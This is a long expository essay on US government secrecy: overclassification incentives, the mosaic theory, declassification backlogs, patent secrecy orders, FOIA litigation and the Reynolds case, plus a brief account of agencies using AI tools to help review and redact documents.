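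In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, another amateur researcher, that described much of the same design, so an injunction against *The Progressive* could no longer keep the information from the public. The government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled, and the magazine published Morland's article.

The courts therefore never settled whether Congress can make a private person's ideas secret from the moment she has them. The judge had granted only a temporary order in a trial court, which does not bind other courts. The government could still threaten to use the law again, and no higher court had ruled on its opponents' strong constitutional objection.

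Falcone suspects that this uncertainty has suited officials. He thinks they have long sensed that American courts could dismantle nuclear secrecy very quickly, and that they defended it aggressively partly from weakness. He may be right about their general attitude. But in 1979 they went to court and defended an injunction for six months, so fear of a ruling cannot have decided what they did at every stage, and Hansen's letter is enough to explain why they stopped.

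DeVolpi, Marsh and two other scientists soon wrote a book about the case, *Born Secret* (1981). Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace* traces how the design went from being the best-known nuclear secret to appearing on the internet and in children's textbooks. He thinks this happened partly because people's idea of the threat changed, since a secret's importance depends on whom officials imagine using it.

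### The mosaic theory

The government's argument that harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined is known among lawyers as the mosaic theory. For example, a shipping notice, a job advertisement and a photograph of a building might each mean little alone but together show where an agency is making a weapon.

The theory describes a real practice. Morland assembled an accurate account of a secret design from interviews and public articles, and intelligence agencies learn about their rivals by combining small pieces of information. It would therefore be a mistake to judge every fact in isolation.

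But the theory greatly expands what officials can call secret. Ten public facts can form forty-five pairs, or 1,013 combinations of two or more. Hardly any of these combinations will reveal anything useful, but an official who wants to withhold one of the facts only has to suggest that somebody might learn something by combining it with others.

The legal scholar David Pozen objects that this claim is "unfalsifiable", as Falcone reports in Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues. For example, if a historian requests a document that looks harmless and says that it reveals nothing, the government can answer that a foreign intelligence service may have the missing pieces. She doesn't know what those pieces are, and the government may say that identifying them would reveal a secret. Even if nobody has used the information for thirty years, an official can say that somebody might still use it.

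Pozen's objection shows why someone outside the government can't tell good mosaic claims from bad ones, though it doesn't show that the claims are usually false. A judge could test a claim better by making officials explain in private which other facts they have in mind and what the combination would reveal. But courts often defer to the government on such questions, so officials have little need to be specific.

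Morland's case also shows the limits of the theory as a reason for secrecy. If one journalist could combine public facts into a bomb design, a government with trained physicists could probably do the same. Suppressing his article might have delayed that government, but the articles he had read would still have been available.

### Controls on unclassified information

Officials have also restricted information that does not qualify for classification. For decades agencies marked unclassified documents with labels such as "for official use only" and "sensitive but unclassified". Employees could usually apply these labels without first determining that disclosure would damage national security, and agencies defined the labels differently.

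In 2010 President Obama ordered agencies to replace these labels with a single category, controlled unclassified information. He limited the category to information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy already required or allowed agencies to protect. The order also said that the label alone should not affect whether an agency had to release a document under disclosure laws such as the Freedom of Information Act.

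The reform was meant to stop agencies inventing their own categories, but it also formally recognized a large body of information that is neither classified nor freely available. Restrictions on this information are milder than classification, and some have obvious purposes, such as protecting personal records. They still let a cautious official limit access when she cannot meet the harm standard for classification.

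### When the boundary moved inward

The definition of a secret has not widened steadily. Restricted Data included civilian nuclear power from the beginning, but after Congress revised the Atomic Energy Act in 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission released a great deal of reactor technology because the government wanted private companies to build power plants.

The Atomic Energy Commission's *12th report* describes how the commission published more technical reports and compilations while the first government and industry reactor projects were getting under way. The commission also gave companies access permits, which let their staff attend seminars, visit its installations and see classified information useful to industry.

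Publication removed information from the secret category, while an access permit let more people see information that remained classified, provided they followed the commission's rules. Counting both as openness would overstate how much was declassified. Even so, the commission published a substantial amount, including its studies for the 1955 Geneva conference.

Jonathan Hunt, writing in Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, emphasises that Cold War officials tried to spread information as widely as possible once they judged it safe. He agrees with Wellerstein that the United States has declassified more than other nuclear powers. The opening of fusion research in 1958 and the later releases on laser fusion support his view.

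In each of these releases, people with influence wanted the information. Presidents and companies wanted civilian reactors. Siegel had investors and newspapers. The Federation of American Scientists recalls that in the 1990s, laser fusion scientists wanted fusion technology, while environmentalists and historians wanted different records. It adds that there was plenty of classified material that nobody wanted. Such material may stay secret simply because nobody presses for its release.

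The reactor releases also helped create later conflicts. The government had tried to separate safe civilian knowledge from dangerous military knowledge, but Wilson points out that this boundary was unstable because people could turn peaceful technology to military use. Once the government encouraged companies to work on nuclear power, some of them became interested in cheaper ways to enrich fuel or produce fusion. Wellerstein told Scienceline that because knowledge "walks around with people", it is extremely difficult to keep a technology secure while encouraging its commercial development.

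## Why officials classify more than the rules require

The presidential order tells officials not to classify information when they are in significant doubt. Yet government studies since the 1950s have repeatedly found widespread overclassification, according to Senate testimony by Elizabeth Goitein (2023) of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that campaigns against excessive secrecy. Broad legal categories allow officials to keep a lot secret, and officials use so much of that freedom largely because of what happens to the person who marks the document.

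### The choice at the desk

In *Secrecy's End* (2021), Yale law professor Oona Hathaway describes choosing classification levels while working at the Pentagon in 2014 and 2015 with a Top Secret clearance. Before she wrote a memo or even an email, she had to decide whether it would be unclassified, Secret or Top Secret, because each level had its own computer system. She usually had a split second to decide. Moving a document to a higher system later was slow, and moving it to a lower one was nearly impossible. As far as she knew, nobody in the offices she dealt with had ever faced discipline for classifying something too highly, but classifying it too low could damage a career and perhaps the country.

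An official in this position gains by classifying when:

*chance of blame × penalty > personal cost of marking*

Society gains when:

*chance of harm × damage > value of the information to others*

The "others" include different agencies, Congress, researchers and the public.

An official's threshold for classifying a memo can be far lower than society's, as some invented figures show. Suppose a memo could do $1 million of damage in the wrong hands and is worth $2,000 to people outside the office. Society should classify it only if the chance of harm is above 1 in 500. The official would lose $500,000 in future earnings if her superiors blamed her for a disclosure, and marking the memo takes $1 of her time. If her chance of blame equals the chance of harm, she will classify whenever that chance is above 1 in 500,000, a threshold a thousand times lower than society's. At a risk of 1 in 10,000,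 the expected damage is only $100, so society should leave the memo open, but the official will classify it because $1 of her time avoids an expected loss of $50.

Officials choose secrecy because its burdens fall almost entirely on other people. In economic terms, Herbert Lin argues in *A Proposal to Reduce Government Overclassification of Information Related to National Security* (2014) that officials overuse classification because it is free to them.

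The comparison is unfair to officials who care about more than their careers. Hathaway and her colleagues also dreaded harming national security, but that worry pushed them towards secrecy too, and nothing at the desk reminded them of the people who might need the memo. Officials are likely to classify less when doing so makes their own work harder. Hathaway noticed significant pressure to classify at lower levels in jobs that involved working with people who had no clearance.

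### How one decision becomes many

People making derivative decisions often have to guess, although in theory these decisions require no judgment. Agencies had more than 2,000 classification guides in 2017, many of them hundreds of pages long. Goitein quotes a State Department guide so broad that it could cover almost anything about certain international disputes. It told staff to classify information about them if its release might "cause or revive conflict or controversy" or "inflame emotions".

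Markings also spread from one document to the next. Agencies are supposed to mark each paragraph, so that a writer can borrow an unclassified paragraph from a Secret report without making her own memo Secret. In 2016 the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees classification, checked 752 classified documents and found that missing paragraph marks were the most common marking error. When these marks are missing, the safest course is to treat everything in the document as classified.

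Suppose, again with invented figures, that a tenth of an office's documents are classified, and that each new memo draws on five documents at random. If none of the documents has paragraph marks, any memo that draws on a classified one will be classified too. About 41 per cent of the new memos will then be classified. If the next round draws only on these new memos, the share will rise to about 93 per cent. Real writers don't choose their sources at random, but the drift does occur, and computer scientists have encountered it too. In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard La Padula devised rules for a computer with several security levels, which barred users from reading material above their clearance or moving information down a level. According to Hathaway, they found that everything drifted to the highest level.

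Officials made about 92 million derivative classification decisions in fiscal year 2011 and 95 million in 2012, when they made some 73,000 original ones. By 2017 the derivative total had fallen to about 49 million. These counts are a poor guide to the growth of secrecy. The total jumped from 23 million in 2008 to 55 million in 2009 largely because agencies stopped counting only finished products and began counting decisions wherever they occurred. Hathaway therefore exaggerates the increase by comparing 3.4 million in 1995 with at least fifteen times as many in recent years. The counts also can't be used to tell whether officials became more secretive or just wrote more, because there is no public total of everything the government produced.

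The oversight office stopped collecting the figures after 2017 because it found classification too hard to measure in digital systems. When Goitein testified in March 2023, the 2017 counts were still the latest public figures. The office continued to count the people with original classification authority, who numbered 1,491 in 2021.

### Caution, prestige and concealment

An official may mark a document out of caution, to make it look important, or to hide something. The best evidence for caution comes from officials' own accounts. In a 2008 study, former staff in the office of the secretary of defense said that, under time pressure, they had classified virtually everything they wrote before a decision. The habit can continue even when no one is thinking about danger. Michael Hayden, who ran both the National Security Agency and the CIA, once complained of getting a "Merry Christmas" email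 marked Top Secret.

Prestige can make classification worthwhile even when there is no risk. A retired intelligence official told the journalist Ted Gup that a high classification kept a paper from ending up at the bottom of the pile and raised its author's standing. Hathaway found that busy people were more likely to notice a message on a classified system, where it was not mixed in with announcements about parking and lunchtime events. Another former official told her that some colleagues chose the highest possible marking for this reason. These are anecdotes from a handful of people, though they agree with one another.

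Some of the evidence for concealment comes from a few documents in which officials wrote down their motive. In 1947 an official concerned with the Atomic Energy Commission's radiation experiments on humans told staff to withhold any document that might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits, and to classify such work as Secret. In the 1960s the FBI classified information about its wiretap on Martin Luther King as Top Secret, although by its own account it was looking for ways to discredit him. The Reynolds case, in which the Air Force withheld a crash report from the victims' widows, is another example of concealment.

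As solicitor general, Erwin Griswold asked the Supreme Court to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He wrote in 1989 that classifiers worried mainly about embarrassing the government, but he had seen an unusually embarrassing set of documents. Officials make tens of millions of classification decisions a year, many of them about routine emails, so caution and habit probably account for far more markings than concealment does. Still, one act of concealment can do more harm than thousands of needlessly classified emails.

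The right reform depends on why an official overclassifies. A promise not to punish honest mistakes might persuade a cautious official to leave a borderline memo unclassified, but it would not change the mind of someone hiding a scandal.

### Secrecy as power and as regulation

The German sociologist Max Weber attributed secrecy more to the organisation than to the individual official. Officials have power over the politicians they serve partly because they know more, so Weber expected every bureaucracy to increase its influence by keeping its work secret. He regarded the official secret as bureaucracy's own invention. The philosopher Sissela Bok, whom Hathaway also cites, adds that concealment lets administrators correct mistakes and change direction without embarrassing explanations.

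Agencies also use secrecy against one another. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described a kind of market in which departments hoard secrets and trade them only for other departments' secrets. Former intelligence officers told the *Washington Post* that the CIA had raised the classification of some of its most sensitive information to keep staff at the National Counterterrorism Center from seeing it.

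Weber's account doesn't fit the 1990s well, however. In *The Perils of Keeping Secrets* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999), Steven Aftergood points out that the executive branch released hundreds of millions of pages in that decade, mostly on its own initiative, and that much of the opposition came from Congress. If bureaucracies keep secrets to gain power over legislators, one would expect the executive branch to resist disclosure and Congress to push for it.

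The *Overview* (1997) of Moynihan's Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy argues that secrecy is best understood as a form of government regulation. Presidents had built most of the system through executive orders, and Congress had done little beyond holding occasional hearings. Moynihan called secrecy the "ultimate mode" of regulation because "the citizen does not even know that he or she is being regulated".

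This helps explain why officials do not consider the harm secrecy does when they classify. A factory owner who thinks a safety rule is too expensive can read it, add up what it costs her and complain to her representative. A researcher who could have used a classified report usually does not know it exists, so she does not complain. People sometimes notice when the government withdraws information they are used to having, so Moynihan's argument applies best to information the public has never seen. In 2017 the Pentagon classified figures on troops overseas that it had routinely published, and a lawsuit eventually forced it to release them.

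The commission considered secrecy essential to wartime codebreaking and to the talks that preceded President Nixon's visit to China in 1972. But it complained that the system neither protected nor released information particularly well.

Wellerstein puts more emphasis on the rules themselves. The censors he found in the archives had doubts but could not safely break the rules, and they were not overclassifying for their own advantage. If a guide needlessly lists a fact as secret, an official who marks it secret is following the rules, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the guide or failed to revise it. Wellerstein's evidence comes mainly from people who administered nuclear secrecy, whereas Hathaway worked among policy staff who marked their own emails, and both may well be right about the people they studied. But changing officials' incentives will do little if the guide leaves them no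 choice.

### How much is overclassified

People with long experience of classified material have made some startling estimates.

| Who | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Defense Department task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz, 1970 | Classified scientific and technical information could shrink by as much as 90 per cent |
| Rodney McDaniel, National Security Council official under President Reagan | Only 10 per cent of classification protects legitimate secrets |
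| Carol Haave, senior Defense Department official, 2004 | 50 per cent overclassification |
| William Leonard, head of the Information Security Oversight Office, 2004 | More than 50 per cent of information that may meet the criteria should still not be classified |

Goitein and Hathaway, the sources for these figures, mention no sample or method for any of them. The estimates also measure different things. The Seitz task force was discussing only science and technology. Leonard included information that officials had classified within the rules, so part of his figure reflects criticism of the rules themselves. McDaniel also estimated that protecting bureaucratic turf accounted for as much as 90 per cent of classification. Goitein reports this separately, but it is still McDaniel's opinion, so it adds no independent support.

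The share of requested records that agencies release is an imperfect measure of overclassification. Goitein and Shapiro (2011), in *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, report that when members of the public asked agencies to review particular records, the agencies agreed to release at least part of them 92 per cent of the time. But people request records they think are worth having and likely to be releasable. Many of these records are old, and a record can be properly secret when it is written and harmless thirty years later. The figure also includes records from which an agency released only one paragraph.

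A better estimate would need a random sample of recent documents and several independent reviewers, whose disagreements would show how much depends on judgment. Without such an estimate, the claim that officials classify too much is much better supported than any percentage. The people who make this claim include heads of agencies that classify documents and the official who oversaw the classification system, and they had little to gain by criticising it.

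### Proposals to change the incentives

Lin proposes to charge offices for every word they classify. Each office would get a classification budget and could spend whatever it saved on other work. He roughly estimates the price by dividing the $11.6 billion that the government spent on classification in fiscal year 2013 by its 80.2 million classification decisions, which gives about $145 per decision. He assumes that a decision covers a paragraph of forty words, so a Secret word would cost about $3.60, and he sets the price of a Top Secret word at ten times that. A memo with 450 Secret words and 200 Top Secret words would cost its office $8,820.

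In the earlier example, a charge of about $1,000 would bring the official's threshold into line with society's if she treated it as her own money. Lin's charge would fall on her office, so its effect on her would depend on her manager. His price is also an average that includes guards and safes, many of which the government would still need if she wrote fewer secret words. Lin accepts that any price would be a policy choice, like a fine.

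One objection is that analysts might leave out classified details their colleagues need, but he thinks shorter memos would be easier to use and unclassified ones easier to share. He would charge by the word because writers might otherwise cram their secrets into one enormous paragraph. His answer is weaker on the risk that Congress would take back the savings, which would remove the incentive. The scheme also provides no way to distinguish justified secrets from unjustified ones. He recommends trying it in a few offices first.

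Hathaway suggests capping the number of documents each agency may classify at its average for the previous three years. An agency that wanted to exceed its cap would have to buy unused allowance from another. This would limit secrecy without anyone having to set a price for each classified word. But it needs reliable counts, which the government stopped publishing in 2017, and the jump in 2009 showed how much a total can change when agencies count differently. An agency could also stay under the cap by putting more secrets into fewer documents.

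Her more modest ideas include software that would alert employees when they classify more than their peers, and a prompt asking for a brief reason whenever they classify something. Goitein and Shapiro would also require reasons, and would have each agency's inspector general audit a sample of decisions. Officials who repeatedly did badly in the audits would face increasing penalties. Officials would not be punished for leaving ambiguous material unmarked. Anyone who successfully challenged a marking would receive a small cash award.

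Of these proposals, written reasons combined with audits seem the most promising. They reduce the cautious official's fear, make concealment harder, and would produce the sample that the estimates lack. They would add little work for original classifiers, who each make only thirty or forty original decisions a year, according to official figures. Derivative decisions are far more numerous, and Goitein hopes software will eventually help with those.

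Presidents have mostly changed the rules without changing what happens in practice to people who ignore them. Nixon's 1972 order allowed reprimands for repeated abuse, Carter's 1978 order added suspension and dismissal, and Obama's also covers negligent overclassification. But agencies have no regular way of finding offenders, and as far as Goitein can tell, no one has ever lost a job or classification authority for overclassifying. In 1994 an official commission proposed that each agency appoint an ombudsman to sample its documents and identify who was making mistakes, but the government never adopted the idea.

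Such reforms would reduce the freedom of the agencies that have to carry them out, and Lin expects the executive branch to resist anything that makes classification harder. Obama set up a committee of senior agency officials to consider further changes, but it issued no public recommendations. Goitein therefore wants Congress to act. In 2010 Congress required more training and permitted cash awards for responsible classification. But Aftergood had warned in Issues in Science and Technology that the Congress of the late 1990s might do more to promote secrecy than to restrain it.

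Obama's order had some effect. By 2012, agencies had reviewed 3,103 classification guides and cancelled or merged 869. Original classification decisions fell by 20 per cent the following year, which the oversight office attributed partly to the review. Goitein thinks the order helped reduce the amount classified each year. Hathaway sees little lasting gain, because derivative classification decisions rose steeply and then fell back to about their 2009 level.

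Since 2017, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, has had to explain in its classification guide why each listed item is classified, what damage disclosure could do, and how staff can discuss the item in unclassified terms. Goitein offers this as proof that requiring written reasons is workable, but she gives no figures on whether the agency now classifies less.

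## Why secrets accumulate and are seldom released

Better incentives would slow the creation of new secrets but would not release those the government already holds. Someone has to decide to release them, and the people who review old records face much the same lopsided risks as those who classify new ones.

### Secrets as a stock

Suppose a government fills 100 boxes with secret records every year and opens each box after exactly twenty-five years. The number of closed boxes rises to 2,500 and stays there, because from then on 100 boxes open each year while another 100 arrive. Now suppose officials may keep a tenth of the boxes closed for ever. Only ninety open each year, so once the first boxes fall due:

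*closed boxes = 2,500 + 10 × years since the first releases*

After a century, the government would hold 3,250 closed boxes, and the number would keep rising without limit. Exempting a smaller share would slow the growth but not stop it. If the exempt boxes were opened after fifty years, the total would level off at 2,750.

Ordinary classification is meant to expire. Agencies need approval from an appeals panel to keep records classified past 25 years, and again past 50 and 75. Restricted Data has no end date, so it can stay classified indefinitely.

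The model also assumes that the government produces no more secrets than it used to. If the yearly total grows by 3 per cent, then for every 100 boxes that arrive this year only about 48 fall due, because that is how many the government filled twenty-five years ago.

Review can matter more than exemptions or growth. In the earlier example of a steady 100 boxes a year, staff might have to read each box before it opens but have time for only 60. If they exempt a tenth of those, 54 boxes open and 6 stay closed. The other 40 go unread, so the stock grows by 46 boxes a year instead of 10.

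### Why review takes so long

In fiscal year 2024, agencies had the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff working on declassification, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The largest group, 539, handled Freedom of Information requests. Another 390 dealt with records due for automatic release, and only 45 did systematic reviews of historical records exempted from automatic release.

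Reviewers usually read classified records page by page before releasing them. In *Testimony of Thomas Blanton*, Blanton (2016) told Congress that a single classified word could keep a whole document closed until another review years later. He spoke as a frustrated requester, since he directed the National Security Archive, which had filed more than 50,000 information requests. He wanted whole categories of records to open on a fixed date without anyone reading them. Agencies object that old files contain Social Security numbers and other private details. Blanton thought software could find those easily, which is probably true of numbers in a standard format but less true of a misfiled weapon detail.

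Many documents also contain information from several agencies, each of which can object to their release. If four agencies each independently clear 90 per cent of the documents they review, a document has a 66 per cent chance of getting through all four. Blanton described a 1986 paper containing the Joint Chiefs of Staff's comments on a draft strategy towards the Soviet Union. In 2016 neither the defense secretary's office nor the National Security Council objected to releasing it in full, but one official on the Joint Staff did. The Pentagon blacked out much of the text, although another of its offices had released the whole document in 2010.

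Even a single reviewer may censor the same document differently at different times. Blanton's organisation received two copies of a White House email to Colin Powell, then deputy national security adviser. One experienced official had reviewed both, a little over a week apart. He removed the middle of one copy and the top and bottom of the other. He later told Blanton that newspaper stories had probably made different subjects seem sensitive each time.

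Declassifying Formerly Restricted Data, which covers the military use of nuclear weapons, requires the consent of both the Energy and Defense Departments. After the Cold War, for example, the Energy Department proposed releasing the current size of the American nuclear stockpile, but the Defense Department blocked it, according to *An Inquiry into the Dynamics of Government Secrecy* (Aftergood, 2013). In 2010 the Obama administration announced that the country had held 5,113 warheads in September 2009. It hoped that Russia and China would publish their own totals. They did not, and by 2013 the current American figure was secret again. Later administrations have alternately published and withheld it.

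Reviewers also fear the blame for a mistaken release, and Congress made that risk much more vivid at the end of the 1990s.

### The experiment of the 1990s

After the Cold War, the government tried to release many more of its secrets. Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's first energy secretary, began with nuclear secrets, which the president could not declassify by executive order alone. In December 1993 she launched what became known as the Openness Initiative by disclosing more than 200 nuclear tests that the United States had never announced. She also released figures on plutonium production and promised to open records of radiation experiments on people. Her department later brought in outside experts to help review what it still needed to keep secret.

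Clinton's executive order of April 1995 went further with ordinary classified records. Previously, a record generally stayed closed until someone reviewed it and decided to release it. Under the order, historically valuable records more than twenty-five years old would become public automatically in April 2000 unless an agency had found a permitted reason to exempt them. Agencies could therefore no longer keep these records secret by doing nothing.

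Agencies released 204 million pages in 1997, but an average of only 33.5 million a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *America's secret fetish* (2013). *ISOO Reports Nine Percent Drop in Classification* (Aftergood, 2006) gives a total of 29.5 million for fiscal 2005.

The reversal began before the attacks. Agencies had been releasing old files in bulk, and some turned out to contain nuclear information that the 1995 order did not cover. In October 1998 Congress passed an amendment by Senators Jon Kyl and Trent Lott that required agencies to search records page by page for nuclear secrets before releasing them, unless the records were highly unlikely to contain any. A 1999 law extended the search to records already public.

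By 2006, according to the National Security Archive, the Energy Department had surveyed more than 200 million pages at a cost of $22 million and withdrawn about 6,640 of them. That is roughly one page in 30,000, at about $3,300 per page withdrawn. The search may still have been worthwhile, because one page on weapon design could matter more than a million pages of correspondence. But to find those few pages, agencies had to slow the release of an enormous amount of harmless material.

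Soon after the first of these amendments passed, an espionage scare made openness harder to defend. In 1999 a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The government arrested Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, and held him in solitary confinement for about nine months. It never proved that he had spied, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information. The committee mainly alleged theft, which page-by-page review of old archives would not have prevented, but its allegations still made it risky for officials to be seen giving away nuclear information.

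Releases would have fallen somewhat even if Congress had not intervened. Agencies opened the easiest files first, so each further million pages took more work. Clinton and his successor also postponed the automatic deadline to the end of 2006, which gave agencies less reason to hurry. The 1990s are therefore good evidence that agencies can release a great many records quickly when release is the default, but weaker evidence of how long they could have kept up the 1997 pace without that intervention.

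Some agencies even took back released documents. A 2006 audit by the oversight office found that agencies had removed more than 25,000 records from the open shelves of the National Archives since 1995. About a quarter of the withdrawn records that the auditors sampled clearly did not qualify for classification.

### What the latest figures show

The classification system cost $9.2 billion in 2005, a record at the time, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By 2011 the cost had risen to $12.62 billion, according to Aftergood. Blanton put it above $16 billion in 2016, and *To the Grave* (Roebke, 2021), a review of Wellerstein's book, put it at roughly $20 billion. Most of the money goes to guarding secrets and clearing people to see them, and very little to deciding what to classify.

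No comparable total for more recent years is very reliable. Agencies told the Information Security Oversight Office that they had spent $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in 2021, about $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. The office could not tell whether spending had changed that much or agencies had changed how they counted it. It is hard for a government to judge which secrets are worth keeping when it does not know what they cost.

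The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, created by Clinton's 1995 order, hears appeals from people whose declassification requests an agency has refused. In fiscal 2024 it decided 14 appeals, closed 44 without a decision and received 34 new ones. About 1,200 were still waiting. If all 58 of the appeals it decided or closed came from the backlog, the backlog shrank by 24, and at that rate it would take fifty years to clear. One of the appeals the panel decided, which its number suggests had arrived in 2014, concerned documents on American involvement in Laos in 1961. The panel released them in full.

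The delay matters because the panel is unusually willing to disagree with agencies. Its members come from the same departments that do the classifying, yet Aftergood reports that between 1996 and 2011 they released 24 per cent of the disputed documents in full and another 40 per cent in part. People choose which refusals to appeal, so these percentages are a poor guide to classified records as a whole. They do suggest that officials are much more willing to release another agency's secrets than their own. The panel rarely explains its decisions, however, and Blanton saw little sign that agencies had learned from them. Agencies can keep refusing similar requests while the queue grows.

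Another deadline is approaching for many records about the attacks of 11 September 2001, which are now almost twenty-five years old. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) asks for two sets to be released first. One is a 7,000-word summary of what presidential intelligence briefings reported about al-Qaeda in the three years before the attacks. The other is seventeen interviews that the 9/11 Commission held with the president, the vice president and others. The commission had wanted both released. The board, which Congress created in 2000, can only make recommendations.

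### Patent secrecy orders

Patents provide the clearest published record of how secrets accumulate, because the Patent Office counts the secrecy orders imposed, lifted and still in force. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the office must issue a secrecy order whenever the head of an interested agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security. While the order lasts, the office will neither publish the application nor grant the patent, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

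The figures below come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which compiles the Patent Office's data.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

In 2024, agencies lifted more orders than in any of the other four years, but still fewer than one in a hundred. The number of new orders nearly tripled that year, mostly because of the Navy and the Air Force. None of the new orders was a "John Doe" order, the kind imposed on private inventors, although there had been twenty-five the year before.

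The figures for fiscal 2025 are less authoritative. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, an unsigned web article dated 2024 but evidently updated since, gives 102 new orders, 30 lifted and 6,543 in force. That total is exactly the official 2024 total plus the new orders minus those lifted. *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law, gives the same total and counts 18 John Doe orders.

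The number of secrecy orders in effect fell from 5,540 in 1994, then climbed back to 5,445 by 2013 (Federation of American Scientists, 2013). Outsiders can't easily judge whether the recent growth is justified because the government has not released its current criteria for imposing the orders, as the Federation noted in its account of the 2018 figures.

### Software that releases and software that redacts

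Officials have turned to software because neither Congress nor the agencies seem likely to hire thousands more reviewers. In 2022 the State Department began using AI to help review old diplomatic cables, which had become too numerous for people to read. The first public release followed in late 2023, and by June 2024 the system had helped review 450,000 cables. The CIA demonstrated its own review tools to the Public Interest Declassification Board in July 2025, and a university research laboratory has been testing models on real government data.

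Other agencies are using AI to help decide what to remove. In September 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that Customs and Border Protection would use Google's AI tools to suggest redactions in documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act, with staff making the final decisions. The agency expected the system to handle documents for more than a tenth of its requests by the end of the month, according to 24 Kanal's *США хочуть доручити ШІ приховувати дані в державних документах*, a Ukrainian account of the report. A scholar at the University of Florida warned that such software could become a very powerful tool for secrecy.

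In the box model, the stock grew by forty-six boxes a year when staff read sixty and exempted a tenth of them. If software let them read all hundred but led them to withhold thirty, the stock would grow by only thirty. Faster review could therefore be worth some excess caution. But a withheld box is harder to get released than an unread one, because a requester has to overturn an official finding against release. The agencies' descriptions of these systems reported so far do not include the error rates needed to judge whether the faster review would outweigh the extra withholding. Agencies would also keep their right to object to release.

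### Why outsiders rarely force release

The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 has nine exemptions. The first covers information that officials have properly classified. The third covers information that another law protects, which includes Restricted Data. The fifth covers internal deliberations, but in 2016 Congress ended that protection for records at least twenty-five years old. According to Blanton, the change forced the CIA to release a draft history of the Bay of Pigs invasion, which mostly revealed an internal power struggle.

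A person whose request fails can sue. In 1974 Congress overrode President Ford's veto to give judges clear authority to examine classified documents in private and decide whether the classification was proper. Judges have made little use of this authority. Aftergood writes that courts "almost never overrule classification decisions" in these lawsuits. In February 2012, for the first time in many years, a judge ordered an agency to release a classified document, but an appeals court reversed the order in 2013.

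Judges usually explain their deference by saying that they lack the expertise to predict harm to national security. Aftergood's lawsuit over the intelligence budget shows how far that deference can go. The CIA published the 1997 total under pressure from the suit and then published the 1998 total. When he asked for the 1999 total, CIA director George Tenet swore that disclosure would damage national security, because foreign governments could infer from the changes how the United States judged its own spy agencies. The court accepted this, although nobody had shown any harm from the earlier releases.

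The intelligence budget did eventually become public. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission argued that an open budget would help free the intelligence agencies from the Pentagon, which controlled most of their money. Congress required annual disclosure in 2007, over the White House's objections, and by 2010 the nominee to lead the agencies was praising it. Aftergood concludes that entrenched secrecy can collapse when disclosure serves an agency's interests. That seems to explain why the agencies changed their position, but Congress still had to pass a law to get the figures released.

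### *United States v. Reynolds*

Judges' deference to the government in secrecy cases owes much to a lawsuit over an aeroplane crash. In October 1948 a B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, during a test of secret electronic equipment, killing nine men. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

The Air Force refused to hand over the report, saying that its release would harm national security and the development of secret equipment. The trial judge asked to read it in private. When the government would not let him, he treated the widows' claim of negligence as proved and awarded them damages, and an appeals court upheld the ruling.

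In 1953 the Supreme Court reversed those rulings by six votes to three. It held that the government may withhold evidence if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets, and that a judge who is satisfied of the danger should not insist on seeing the evidence, even alone in chambers. The majority, which had not read the report, pointed out that the widows could question the surviving crew members instead. The widows later settled for less than the trial judge had awarded.

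The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and in 2000 the daughter of one of the dead engineers found a copy through the internet. The report described an engine fire, mistakes by the crew, and a failure to fit heat shields that Air Force instructions required. It contained no technical details of the secret equipment.

The families accused the government of deceiving the Supreme Court, but they lost in 2005. The appeals court thought the Air Force's claim could reasonably have covered the workings of the B-29, which was still in service in the early 1950s, as well as the electronics. *Reynolds* is therefore weaker evidence of a deliberate lie than its reputation suggests, but much better evidence of what goes wrong when nobody outside the agency checks what it withholds. If the trial judge had spent an hour reading the report, he could have removed anything sensitive and let the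 widows see the rest.

### Congress and the courts

Congress could change the rules for both judges and agencies. The Moynihan Commission's most important recommendation in 1997 was a classification law that would have made officials weigh the public's interest in information against the harm of releasing it. Secrets would have expired after ten years unless an agency renewed them, and nearly all would have expired after thirty. The commission was unanimous, and its members included Moynihan, a Democrat, and Jesse Helms, one of the Senate's most conservative Republicans.

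A bill followed, but Congress never enacted it. The Columbia Journalism Review partly blames Moynihan, who diagnosed the problem well but did not build a coalition to fix it, and says the 2001 attacks ended any remaining optimism. The commission also proposed a national centre for declassification, which took more than ten years to appear, and agencies kept control over what it could release. Congress has done more when a single subject caught the public's attention. In 1992, after Oliver Stone's film *JFK*, it passed a law on the Kennedy assassination records that created a review board, which opened millions of pages.

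Although the secrecy system looks almost impregnable from outside, officials often feared that the courts would strike it down, as Michael Falcone argues in his review for Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues. At the 1951 espionage trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, for example, security rules limited what prosecutors could say, so they had to play on the jury's fears and hope that the defence would not probe certain subjects. They also trusted the press not to print too much, which proved a mistake. Falcone cautions against exaggerating this weakness, since the government still executed the Rosenbergs.

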